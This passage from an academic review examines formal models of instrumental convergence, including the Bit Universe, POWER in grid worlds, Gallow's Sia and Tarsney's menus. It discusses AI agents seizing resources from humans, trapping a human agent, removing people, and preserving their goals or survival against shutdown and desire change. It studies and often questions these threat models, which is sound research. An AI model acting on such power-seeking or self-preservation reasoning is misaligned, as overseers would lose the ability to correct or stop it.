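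Their toy example, the Bit Universe, illustrates this. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

Suppose people live in region *h*, which contains 1011 and has a weight of 0. Region *a* contains 0000 and has a weight of 1, and the agent starts with no energy. If it leaves *h* alone, it has to burn two bits of *a* to change the other two, for a utility of 2. If it burns all four bits of *h*, it can change all four bits of *a*, for a utility of 4. The agent does best by destroying everything in *h*, although its utility doesn't depend on what *h* contains.

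How much of *h* the agent burns depends on how much energy it can use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that it burns all of *h*'s bits, or all but one, if the regions it cares about contain at least as many 0s as *h* has bits. If *a* contained 1110 instead, the agent would need only one unit of energy to achieve its goal. It would then have no reason either to burn or to spare the rest of *h*. Theorem 2 guarantees only that the agent takes something, and the agent has reason to take everything only if its goal can keep using more.

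Now suppose that burning anything in *h* also reduces the agent's utility. In the original example, burning *h* gains 2 units, so a penalty of 1 doesn't protect *h* but a penalty of 3 does. Caring about *h* doesn't protect it if the agent wants something different from what the people there want. Suppose *h* contains 0101 and the people there like it that way, but the agent wants as many 1s in *h* as possible. It will burn one 0 and change the other to a 1, leaving three 1s and an X.

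These theorems apply to every utility function that meets their conditions, but they don't show how many do. If an agent's utilities for the states of each region were independent random draws, the agent would almost never be exactly indifferent to a region, and Theorem 3 would apply only when the gain elsewhere was large enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are thinking of goals like making paperclips or curing cancer, which leave out most of what people care about.

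### Costs and resistance

The result needs several assumptions about what taking resources costs and who can prevent it:

- Extraction has to pay for itself at every step. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and repay it later. Under their formal definition, panels qualify only if a single step covers both the building and the repayment.
- Idle resources don't decay, and nobody can steal them.
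- Delay costs nothing, because only the final state counts, and the agent can act in every region at once.
- People in one region can make extraction there harder, but they can't retaliate in another region.
- The agent knows how every region will respond to its actions.
- The agent isn't part of the world it acts on, so nobody can destroy it unless the modeller adds a special rule for its death.

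Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge the last two as limitations. They also say that the model can include other agents only if the agent being modeled can predict the results of its actions in the regions those others occupy. Tarsney argues that results with such specific rules can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

The assumptions about how many resources an action uses matter most when the question is whether a powerful AI would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued that it would, because resources are so abundant. They reply that an agent that can collect sunlight in the asteroid belt may still gain by stripping the Earth as well, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. They find that implausible, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about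 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in biomass. But these figures measure only the gain, and the resources used would depend largely on how well people could resist, which the model doesn't estimate.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only while trade is the most profitable way to get resources. Suppose trade yields 3 units and seizure yields 10, minus the costs of conflict. If conflict costs 8 units, the agent trades, and if it costs 1, the agent seizes. Some writers expect powerful agents to cooperate with people because trade is useful for most goals, but the model leads Benson-Tilsen and Soares to think it reasonable to expect trade only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Whether any AI will be that powerful is an empirical question that their theorems don't address.

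### POWER in a maze

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed POWER, the average optimal value available from a state, in small grid worlds. An agent occupies one cell and can stay or move to a neighbouring one. With one agent, each cell's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The last post in his series, Harris and Suo (2022), *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, uses a maze with 31 open cells.

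For a very short-sighted agent, only the next step matters. If it can occupy any of *n* cells next, its POWER is close to *n*/(*n* + 1), as in a choice between *n* end states. At a dead end it can stay or go back, which gives 2/3. In a corridor it has three choices, which gives 3/4, and at a junction of three corridors it has four, which gives 4/5. Harris's computations with γ at 0.01 show this pattern, with POWER highest at junctions and lowest at dead ends.

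When γ is 0.99, POWER is highest near the centre of the maze. The agent can reach any cell in at most 7 steps from one central junction, while the bottom right corner is at least 10 steps from another junction. Harris suggests that far-sighted agents might therefore compete for the same few cells.

But the differences in POWER between cells shrink as γ approaches 1. A single agent can reach every cell of the maze from every other, so wherever it starts, it can eventually settle in the best of the 31 cells. Every cell's POWER therefore approaches 31/32. A far-sighted agent still prefers the centre, but it would sacrifice little to get there.

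### A second agent with independent goals

Harris then added a second agent, with H representing a human and A an AI. H first learns an optimal policy for each of its possible reward functions while A moves at random. Harris then freezes H's policies and trains A to respond optimally to them. This represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed. A's POWER is its average optimal score. H's POWER is the average score of its frozen policies, which may no longer be optimal now that A has goals of its own.

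To measure conflict, Harris calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all their joint positions. A value of −1 would mean that positions with more POWER for one always have proportionally less for the other. On a grid of nine cells, with unrelated reward functions, the correlation was about −0.5. Harris and Suo report these values for the maze, again with unrelated reward functions:

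| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Harris and Suo use the term "instrumental misalignment-by-default" for cases where two agents have unrelated goals, but what is useful to one tends to be bad for the other. They compare two positions of the agents H and A, with H in the same cell in both and the discount factor γ at 0.1. When the agents can share cells, H has a POWER of 0.680 if A is in a corridor and 0.653 if A is at a junction, where A has more options.

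If the agents can't share a cell, the order reverses, to 0.640 and 0.651, because in the first position A is next to H and blocks its way. Short-sighted agents both lose POWER when they are next to each other, so they share an interest in keeping apart, which makes the correlation less negative.

For far-sighted agents, the ban on sharing cells makes the conflict worse. A can now trap H in a dead-end corridor at the upper right of the maze. A's POWER is highest in exactly the positions where it can do this, while H's is relatively low there. Harris and Suo say that evidence of the blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, though they don't show the data. A's high POWER in these positions means that the option is valuable to A on average, but it doesn't measure how often A would use it.

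Much of the conflict comes from how the experiment defines a goal. The two agents' goals are statistically independent, but each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions, so whenever A moves, all the cells around H have new rewards for H. If each agent instead cared only about its own cell and they could share cells, each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position. The correlation between the two agents' POWER across all 961 joint positions would then be exactly zero.

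Harris also varied how similar the two agents' goals were on the nine-cell grid. If the agents always have the same rewards, their POWER is identical everywhere, and H benefits from A's freedom. H's POWER is 0.9206 when A is in the centre and H is in a corner, compared with 0.9139 when they swap places. Harris then tested intermediate cases by giving the agents identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. The correlation between their POWER values stayed negative until this probability reached about 0.2. That threshold depends on the method of mixing, so it doesn't measure how much alignment a real AI would need.

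Harris and Suo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. They report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. A's initial behaviour was random in all the reported results, but in early tests it affected the outcome fairly strongly.

### Whether one agent's power costs another

Tarsney uses a pizza order to show that one person's power doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. A group of friends all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend can therefore bring about any possible order with certainty. Tarsney treats power as the ability to influence outcomes, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

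This stops working if the friends want different toppings and won't defer to each other. One person can then be sure of getting anchovies only if nobody else can prevent it. Tarsney concludes that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents' goals conflict and they aren't willing to defer. He leaves open exactly when disempowering others becomes a convergent goal.

Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended POWER to games with several players. A follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, summarises their main formal result, which is that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games. These are games of pure conflict, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. The earlier project also had a partial result in the opposite direction for games in which all players receive the same payoff. The follow-up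 treats these two cases as the extremes of a hypothesised general relationship between scarcity and how well the players' goals agree.

A coin game illustrates the constant-sum case. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first gets 1 point if the sides match, and the second gets 1 point if they differ. Let a player's power be the best average score available against the other's current strategy. If both always show heads, the first player already gets 1 point, and the second could get 1 by switching to tails, so their powers add up to 2. If both choose at random, neither can average more than 1/2, so their powers add up to 1. The players' powers can add up to more than the fixed total of 1 point only when at least one of them is playing badly.

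Agents with compatible goals can still compete for the means to achieve them. Suppose one agent in the Bit Universe wants 1s in region *a* and another wants 1s in region *b*. Neither cares how the other's region ends up, but both need energy, and neither can burn a bit that the other has already burned. Some other convergent means are easier to share. Two agents can both stay alive, and one can copy information without taking it from the other. An argument that convergent goals lead to conflict therefore has to specify which means are scarce.

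An argument that agents will seek power also has to show that taking power from others is worthwhile. Tarsney points out that in a world with many powerful agents, nobody may have a realistic chance of near-absolute power, and seeking more power can be risky and rule out other good options, such as a quiet private life. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts that removing humans would preserve an agent's options.

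### Hidden and infinite worlds

Unlike the 2021 theorem, the retargetability theorem isn't restricted to finite, fully observable environments, but Turner and Tadepalli say they don't see how to apply it to partially observable decision processes with infinitely many states. Their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge* avoids much of this problem because the game is deterministic and starts in a known state, so a perfect planner can work out every move in advance.

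Hidden information can remove the tendency, because extra options are of little use to an agent that can't tell them apart. Suppose an agent can shut down or choose one of three closed doors, each leading to a different room where it will stay forever, and the rewards for these four outcomes are independent and uniform. If the agent knows which room is behind each door, staying on is best three-quarters of the time. If it doesn't know, it can only pick a room at random, and staying on is best only half the time.

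For some goals the majority reverses. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 10, 9, 8 and 0. If the agent can't tell the doors apart, shutdown is better than a random room unless shutdown is worth 0, so shutdown is best under three-quarters of the arrangements. If the agent can first look behind the doors at no cost, staying on is again best under three-quarters of them. The tendency therefore depends on what the agent can find out as well as on the number of outcomes.

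In an infinite world, an agent may have infinitely many strategies and no best one. For example, if stopping after *k* days gives a utility of 1 − 1/*k*, waiting one more day is always better, so no stopping time is optimal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that everything in their model is finite.

The counting argument also needs a finite list of items to permute. An infinite world can meet this condition if the agent's goal depends on only a few features, such as the four item values in *Montezuma's Revenge*. But if a goal gives separate values to infinitely many outcomes, its orbit can be infinite, and the claim that twice as many members favour survival may be meaningless. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, even though only every second whole number is even. We could replace the count with a probability distribution over goals, but the result would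 then depend on which distribution we chose.

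## What randomly chosen desires favour

*Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) uses a probability distribution over goals instead of a count of possible goals, and ordinary decision theory instead of a Markov decision process. Gallow imagines an ideally rational superintelligence called Sia whose desires nobody knows, and asks whether we could still predict some of her choices. He counts an option as convergent if Sia is more likely to choose it than if all her options were equally likely. With *n* options, that means a probability above 1/*n*, so a convergent option can still be unlikely.

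### How the draw works

A "world" in this model is one way things could turn out, as far as Sia can tell, and there are finitely many worlds. Sia's desires assign each world *W* a number, *D*(*W*), which is higher if *W* would satisfy her more. She chooses an act *A* that maximises expected utility, the sum of *D*(*W*) over all worlds, with each weighted by *P*(*W* | *A*), the probability of *W* given that she performs *A*.

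Gallow then draws *D* at random, under three main constraints:

- Every world has the same expected value, μ.
- A world's value is as likely to be *x* above μ as *x* below it.
- The values are independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about the others.

Gallow also assumes that values vary continuously, so exact ties have zero probability. He intends the constraints to respect Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, on which we can't infer anything about what Sia wants from her intelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that Sia has desires and that we should treat them as random, but notes that training her for a task might make her more likely to want to do it.

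Each world includes what Sia does, so two different acts never lead to the same world. Gallow calls this a "grand world" decision. If Sia wants to calculate the digits of pi, she may prefer not to interrupt the calculation to seize anyone's atoms, and the model should allow for that preference. Gallow contrasts this with the "small world" decisions studied by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and by Turner and colleagues, where different acts can have the same result.

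### Why a single choice has no general bias

For any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. This is because reflecting her desires around μ, so that each value *D*(*W*) becomes 2μ − *D*(*W*), reverses every preference between acts, and the constraints make the reflected desires as likely as the original ones.

Suppose μ is 0. Act *A* is certain to lead to a world worth 4, and act *B* is equally likely to lead to a world worth 6 or one worth −2. Sia prefers *A*, because its expected value is 4 and *B*'s is 2. The reflection flips the sign of each world's value, so *A* is now worth −4 and *B* is worth −2, and she prefers *B*. Every set of desires that favours *A* has an equally likely partner that favours *B*. So if Sia can only seize a data centre or leave it alone, and she makes no further choices, she is as likely to prefer seizing it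 as leaving it alone.

With *n* ≥ 3 options, one act can be more likely than the others to be best even though every pair is evenly matched, because the best act has to beat all its rivals at once. An act's probability of being best is never above 1/2, because it beats any particular rival only half the time. Gallow proves that this probability is also never below 1/2^(*n* − 1).

| Number of options | Even split | Lower limit | Upper limit |
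|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.2% | 50% |

Adding options leaves more room for one to be several times likelier than it would be if all were equally likely, but in a one-off choice, none becomes more than 50% likely.

### Leaving less to chance

The bias within these limits favours acts with predictable results. To derive it, Gallow assumes that the value of every world comes from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. An act's expected utility then has a standard deviation of

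σ × √(the sum over all worlds of *P*(*W* | *A*)²)

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ if its result is certain, 0.71σ if it is a coin toss between two worlds, and 0.32σ if it could lead to any of ten worlds with equal probability. Expected utility averages the values of the possible worlds, so it tends to be closer to the mean, μ, when there are many of them. An act with a certain result more often has an extreme expected utility, so it is more often the best or the worst option.

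Suppose Sia can choose either of two certain results or a coin toss between two other worlds. Each certain result is best about 34.8% of the time, and the coin toss is best about 30.4% of the time. If she instead has one certain act and two acts that each spread over ten worlds, the certain act is best about 43% of the time and each of the others about 28%. Gallow's own illustration has probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

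The bias is much stronger in a small world. There, if the coin toss leads to one of the same two worlds as the certain acts, it is never better than both acts, because the average of two numbers can't be higher than the larger one. In a grand world, Sia might enjoy not knowing what will happen, which could make the coin toss her favourite.

None of this closely matches Bostrom's list of convergent means. If Sia improves her own thinking, she may leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what she would choose once she was smarter. Gallow adds that if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, the results of keeping her alive may be harder to predict than the results of ending her life.

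### Keeping one's present desires

Bostrom also lists keeping one's final goals, and Gallow largely agrees. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or first change her desires in a way that will make her choose *a*. The three possible worlds are that she keeps her desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. Changing her desires is best only if the third world is better than both of the others.

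If the three values come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so Sia keeps her desires with probability 2/3. If the distributions differ but still meet the three constraints, the probability is between 1/2 and 3/4. With ten prizes and identical distributions, the probability rises to 10/11, or about 91%.

The bias arises because Sia will pick whichever prize she now prefers if she keeps her desires, but will choose by a different standard if they change. It would remain even if she were unsure what her changed self would pick. If her changed self were equally likely to pick *a* or *b*, changing her desires would amount to a coin toss, and with normally distributed values she would keep her desires about 70% of the time.

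Gallow does not claim that every decision works like this. In one of his counterexamples, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing either button makes her want to press the other instead. She can't achieve anything she wants without letting her desires change.

### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The argument for instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality.

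Southan and colleagues give the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Nobody offers her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday eating it is no longer her goal. They conclude that she never fails to take a means required for a goal she has at the time.

A critic in the forum discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies by modifying another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall at that moment and must keep the goal to get one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection, and answer that means-rationality doesn't forbid people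 from setting themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when the failure occurs.

Marian's choice depends on which goal she uses to judge the future. Suppose a blue wall is worth 1 to her and pressing the button subtracts 0.1. If she uses her present goal, pressing is worth 0.9 and not pressing is worth 0. If she judges each future by the goal she would have in it, she could adopt the goal of leaving the wall alone and get the full 1. A commenter in the same discussion points out that an agent that judges futures this second way would want to switch immediately to goals that are very easy to achieve.

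Southan answers that the paper assumes neither kind of agent and doesn't predict what an AI would do. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, and claims only that giving it up breaks no rule of instrumental rationality. Gallow's result still holds for Sia, who judges every world by her present desires, even worlds in which she comes to want something else. But Southan's point shows that the result depends on her judging worlds this way. The commenter expects real systems to do the same, because humans roughly do and current AI systems seem to. Southan finds this plausible, but calls it a separate argument, narrower in scope than Bostrom's thesis, which is supposed to cover even very alien minds.

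### More choices later

In a sequence of decisions, a particular first move can be much more likely than not. In Gallow's example, one prize is available to Sia each day, and she can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. Suppose there are five prizes, with values drawn from the same distribution, and she has to take the last one if she gets that far. Taking the first prize is best only if it is worth more to her than the other four, which happens 1/5 of the time, so she waits on the first day with probability 4/5. With *n* prizes, the probability is 1 − 1/*n*.

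The upper limit of 1/2 applies to complete plans, so this doesn't contradict it. "Wait" is the first step of four plans, each with a 1/5 chance of being best.

The result holds under both of the main theories of sequential choice. A resolute agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will choose later and picks her first move accordingly. The two can behave very differently if Sia expects to abandon the best plan. In one of Gallow's cases, a sophisticated Sia gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a fact that would make her later depart from that plan. She expects to end up with 9 paperclips, whereas a resolute Sia would expect 99. Gallow therefore warns that the size of the bias towards more choices may differ between resolute and sophisticated agents.

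A bias towards having more choices favours survival in Pac-Man, where staying alive keeps more options open, but it can favour risking death in other games. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. If the values of all the endings are normally distributed, playing is the better first move half the time when only one round is possible, and about 64% of the time when two are. Gallow concludes that in a longer game, a resolute Sia would be much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

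### Valuable means that nobody pursues

Gallow resists the inference from a bias towards more choices to the rest of Bostrom's list, even though resources often increase what an agent can do later. He argues partly that a means can be valuable to agents without their being likely to pursue it. Thorstad, citing him, draws this distinction between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it, and because he might fail.

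Gallow argues that whether a superintelligence like Sia could acquire money and technology with little downside depends on her desires, because a downside is something an agent doesn't want. If her only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, the delay from stopping to develop better technology defeats that goal.

He also thinks that some definitions of power make the claim about value trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends at no cost, then power is always useful, but so are things as minor as free birthday candles. If power means having more options, the claim is not trivial, but it can be false, because more options take longer to consider and having more than others can cause resentment. Nathaniel Sharadin raises a related problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is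 to promote a goal, and that neither of the two kinds of account Sharadin examines supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

Gallow finds no bias towards acquiring resources or improving oneself as such. Randomly chosen desires can favour either in a particular decision if it leaves less to chance or leads to more choices, but either can also leave more to chance or lead to fewer choices. Since he has no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions that Sia might face, he can't say how often each of these effects would occur.

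### Removing humans

Gallow doubts that Sia would protect her goals or her future choices by removing people, even though they could switch her off or change her desires. Other agents tend to force decisions on us, so a future without humans might contain fewer choices for Sia. She also might not be able to predict how people would respond to an attack, so attacking could leave more to chance. And although people may threaten her desires in some ways, they may help to satisfy them in others.

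Even if the biases favoured removing humans over some alternative, that would not make removing humans likely. Gallow compares this to asking someone to pick a number between one and one billion. People like round numbers, so they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they almost certainly won't pick either. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

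This comparison is fair for a single complete plan, but a large group of plans can have a high probability even if each plan in it is unlikely. If nine of ten equally likely plans start with acquiring a computer, Sia acquires the computer 90% of the time, even though each plan has only a 10% chance of being chosen. A similar point about plans that start with improving technology came up when Gallow posted a draft of his paper online for comments.

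Gallow replies in that discussion that two biases then conflict. An early action that leads to more choices belongs to more plans, but those plans tend to be less predictable. He says he has no idea which bias would be stronger in his critic's example.

In simple cases, either can outweigh the other. Suppose one plan without the computer has a guaranteed result, and two plans with it are each spread over ten worlds. If values are normally distributed, Sia gets the computer about 57% of the time, compared with 67% if all three results were guaranteed. Suppose instead that two plans without the computer have guaranteed results, while three plans with it have results that depend almost entirely on chance. Those three plans are all worth about μ, so Sia gets the computer only if both guaranteed results are worth less than that, which happens about a quarter of the time.

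### Whether the draw is neutral

Another objection to the draft was that Gallow draws the value of each world independently. Knowing Sia's opinion of a world with 1,000 paperclips therefore doesn't help us predict her opinion of an otherwise identical world with 1,001. With real goals, similar worlds usually have similar values.

Correcting this could weaken or strengthen the biases. If the last four of the five prizes are near-duplicates that Sia values almost equally, waiting is best only about half the time instead of 4/5 of the time. But suppose each of Sia's possible goals is to make as much as possible of some item, and resources can be turned into any item. Doubling her resources at no cost would then be better under every such goal, whereas under Gallow's draw, she is equally likely to favour either option in a single choice between doubling them and not.

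This second draw violates his requirement that every world have the same expected value, because worlds with more resources are better for Sia on average. Those who believe that most goals benefit from resources will consider this realistic, but anyone who wants to derive the usefulness of resources will object that it is already built into the draw. Gallow asks his critics to say which distribution they would use instead. Tarsney also draws goals at random, but defines power in a way that makes it convergent.

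## Power as a wider range of lotteries

Turner and Tadepalli generalised the 2021 theorem by dropping the requirement that agents choose optimally. Tarsney generalises it differently. His agents still maximise expected utility, but they don't have to act in a Markov decision process, and they can value outcomes in any way. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

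### Trees, menus and random agents

A decision tree represents the agent's situation. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others chance determines the branch with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite set of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at each choice, which can include choosing at random. Each strategy produces one lottery over the outcomes.

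Every position in the tree therefore has a menu, the set of all lotteries the agent could produce from there. A position is worth as much to the agent as the best lottery on its menu.

Tarsney draws the agent's utility function, which assigns each outcome a utility from 0 to 1, from any distribution that meets three conditions: rearranging the utilities among the outcomes never changes the function's probability (symmetry), every set of utility functions with non-zero volume has non-zero probability (regularity), and complete indifference has zero probability. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the outcomes' utilities are independent of each other, so his results have to hold for a wider variety of distributions.

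Suppose an agent with a randomly generated utility function chooses between two positions, one of which has more power under some definition. If the agent values them equally, it picks one at random. Power under that definition is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution over utility functions that meets the three conditions.

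### Four ways to compare menus

Tarsney defines four relations between positions and works out how convergent each one is:

| Relation | The more powerful menu contains | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | The other menu and something more | Strict |
| Interiority | The other menu, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the other menu and something more | Weak |
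| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

With three outcomes, A, B and C, we can draw each lottery as a point in a triangle. Each corner makes one outcome certain, and the centre gives each outcome a chance of 1/3. A menu is a convex region of the triangle, because an agent that can produce two lotteries can also produce any mixture of them. A utility function corresponds to a direction across the triangle, and the agent chooses the point on its menu that lies furthest in that direction.

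If one menu includes everything on another and more, an agent with the larger menu can never do worse, since it can still choose anything on the smaller one. Some agents do better. Because the smaller menu is convex, a straight line separates it from any lottery found only on the larger menu. An agent whose utility increases straight across the line toward that lottery prefers it to everything on the smaller menu. Agents with nearly the same utilities agree, and regularity gives this group a non-zero probability. The remaining agents either prefer the larger menu too or are indifferent and toss a coin, so agents choose the larger menu more than half the time (Proposition 1).

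Suppose the smaller menu has only the lottery that gives each of three outcomes a chance of 1/3. The larger menu adds a lottery that gives A a chance of 1/2 and the other two outcomes 1/4 each. An agent prefers the added lottery if its utility for A is above the average of its three utilities. If a share *p* of agents prefer it and the rest, who are indifferent between the menus, choose each with equal probability, the probability of choosing the larger menu is *p* + (1 − *p*)/2. Either one or two of the three utilities must be above average, so by symmetry *p* lies between 1/3 and 2/3. The agent therefore chooses the larger menu with a probability between 2/3 and 5/6, whatever the distribution.

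**Interiority** requires the larger menu to extend past the smaller one in every direction. If we take the agent's favourite lottery on the smaller menu and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, the new lottery is better and still on the larger menu. This is possible for every agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes, so the agent is certain to choose the larger menu (Proposition 2).

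For example, suppose an agent faces three equally likely outcomes and can raise the probability of any one of them from 1/3 to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. If its utilities are 1, 1/2 and 0, choosing the best outcome raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.7.

Few real choices give an agent all its old options plus new ones. Tarsney argues that if we don't know what an agent wants, our measure of its power shouldn't depend on which outcomes it can bring about. His third relation, permuted inclusion, therefore relabels the outcomes before comparing the menus, much as the 2021 theorem relabels the rooms. A random agent is as likely to prefer a menu to its relabelled copy as the reverse, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive, so weak convergence follows (Proposition 3).

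A wider range of lotteries doesn't give strict convergence, because the added lotteries may appeal only to agents that would have chosen the larger menu anyway. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping A and B turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power. But an agent goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A. These preferences are equally likely, so the agent is no more likely to go down than up.

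The proof has a gap. A menu and its copy are equally popular if the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs, but Tarsney's definition also allows relabellings that move outcomes round in a circle. For example, moving each chance one place along turns a lottery with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for outcomes A, B and C into one with chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The definition gives the two lotteries equal power. But if nearly every possible agent likes exactly one outcome, and each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, about two-thirds of agents choose the second lottery, because it gives better chances of both B and C.

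Turner and colleagues avoid this problem because their definition of a copy allows only relabellings that restore the original labels when applied twice. Tarsney's third and fourth results hold under the same restriction.

**Permuted interiority.** Suppose one position offers only a lottery with chances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 of outcomes A, B and C. The other offers chances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and lets the agent adjust them slightly in any direction. An agent that strongly prefers B to A chooses the first position, so not every agent chooses the wider range of lotteries. An equally likely agent with the utilities of A and B swapped chooses the second.

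Agents that are almost indifferent between A and B break the tie. The two basic lotteries are worth nearly the same to them, so they choose the second position for the freedom to adjust the chances. The general proof finds such agents by gradually changing a utility function that favours a menu into one that favours its relabelled copy. At some point the two menus are equally good, and near that point the freedom to adjust the chances determines the choice (Proposition 4).

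### Survival, information and resources

These relations cover several of the means on Bostrom's and Omohundro's lists, though each case needs some idealisation.

A dead agent can't influence anything, so its menu contains a single lottery. Tarsney supposes that a living agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing. The living agent's menu then includes the dead agent's, which makes survival strictly convergent. He thinks the dead agent's lottery also typically lies away from the edge of the living agent's menu, in which case survival is absolutely convergent.

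This works less well if people treat an idle machine differently from an unplugged one. Suppose the engineers would install a better chess program after unplugging the chess robot. A robot whose goal is good chess can't get the better program installed by standing still, but it could by unplugging itself later, if it were able to.

The stronger result also requires that outcomes not record whether the agent is alive. If they do, death gives zero probability to every outcome in which the agent lives. The lottery after death is then on the boundary of the space of all lotteries, so no menu can extend past it in every direction.

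Information is a cleaner case. Suppose prize A is in one of two boxes and prize B is in the other, but the agent doesn't know which. If it chooses without looking, it can only get a 50% chance of each. If it looks first, it can get A for certain, B for certain or any mixture, and it can still get the original lottery by ignoring what it saw. Looking therefore gives the agent more power by inclusion, but not by interiority if there is a third outcome that neither box can produce.

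Tarsney connects this to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in 1966 that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Treating information as free is an idealisation. The agents also expect to keep the same utilities and to go on maximising, so the plan that looks best at the start still looks best later. They never have a reason to avoid learning something, unlike Gallow's Sia, who gives up paperclips to avoid learning a fact that would make her abandon her plan.

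Money, energy and computing power fit the framework least well. If they make an agent better at pursuing any goal, they give it more power by interiority, and every agent with preferences would want them. Tarsney admits that this "involves quite a bit of idealization", because the agent would have to be able to use the resource to shift probability between any two outcomes. If two outcomes differ only in whether a distant star explodes, no realistic amount of money would shift probability between them, and an agent that cares only about the star has no use for money. Extra money might still give that agent more power by inclusion, if the agent gives up nothing to get it.

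How finely we describe outcomes also explains much of the difference between Tarsney's results and Gallow's. Because Gallow's worlds include the agent's acts, one act's menu can't contain another's. Each act also rules out all the worlds in which the agent performs the other, so neither menu can extend in every direction. Only permuted inclusion can apply, and it gives only weak convergence. Tarsney's stronger results therefore apply only to agents that can reach the same outcome by different routes and don't mind which one they take.

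### Is the result trivial?

Gallow's charge of triviality and his comparison to free birthday candles are about power as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost. He adds that this kind of power depends on what the agent wants, so we couldn't recognise it in an agent whose goals we don't know.

Tarsney concedes that his first two results are elementary. But his relations compare menus without reference to the agent's goals, so Gallow's second point doesn't apply to them. His main reply is that the results also bear on what an agent will sacrifice or risk for power, since an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will give up something to reach it.

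Suppose an agent can stay in a weak position, where each outcome has a chance of 1/3, or try to reach a strong position, where it can raise any outcome to 3/5. The attempt fails with probability *q*, and failure leads to the agent's worst outcome. Trying is better if

*q* < [*u*(strong) − *u*(weak)] / [*u*(strong) − *u*(worst)]

| Agent's utilities | Weak position | Strong position | Highest acceptable risk |
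|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 44% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 29% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 17% |

The first and last rows are the extremes, so every agent with any preferences would accept a 15% risk of its worst outcome.

The reply is more convincing for interiority than for inclusion. A free candle adds to an agent's options, so inclusion counts it as a gain in power, but an agent that doesn't care about candles wouldn't take any risk to get one. If one position has more power than another by inclusion alone, Tarsney can say only that some agents would take a risk to reach it and that none would take a risk to leave it for the other. Interiority doesn't count the candle as a gain in power, because a candle doesn't help with every goal.

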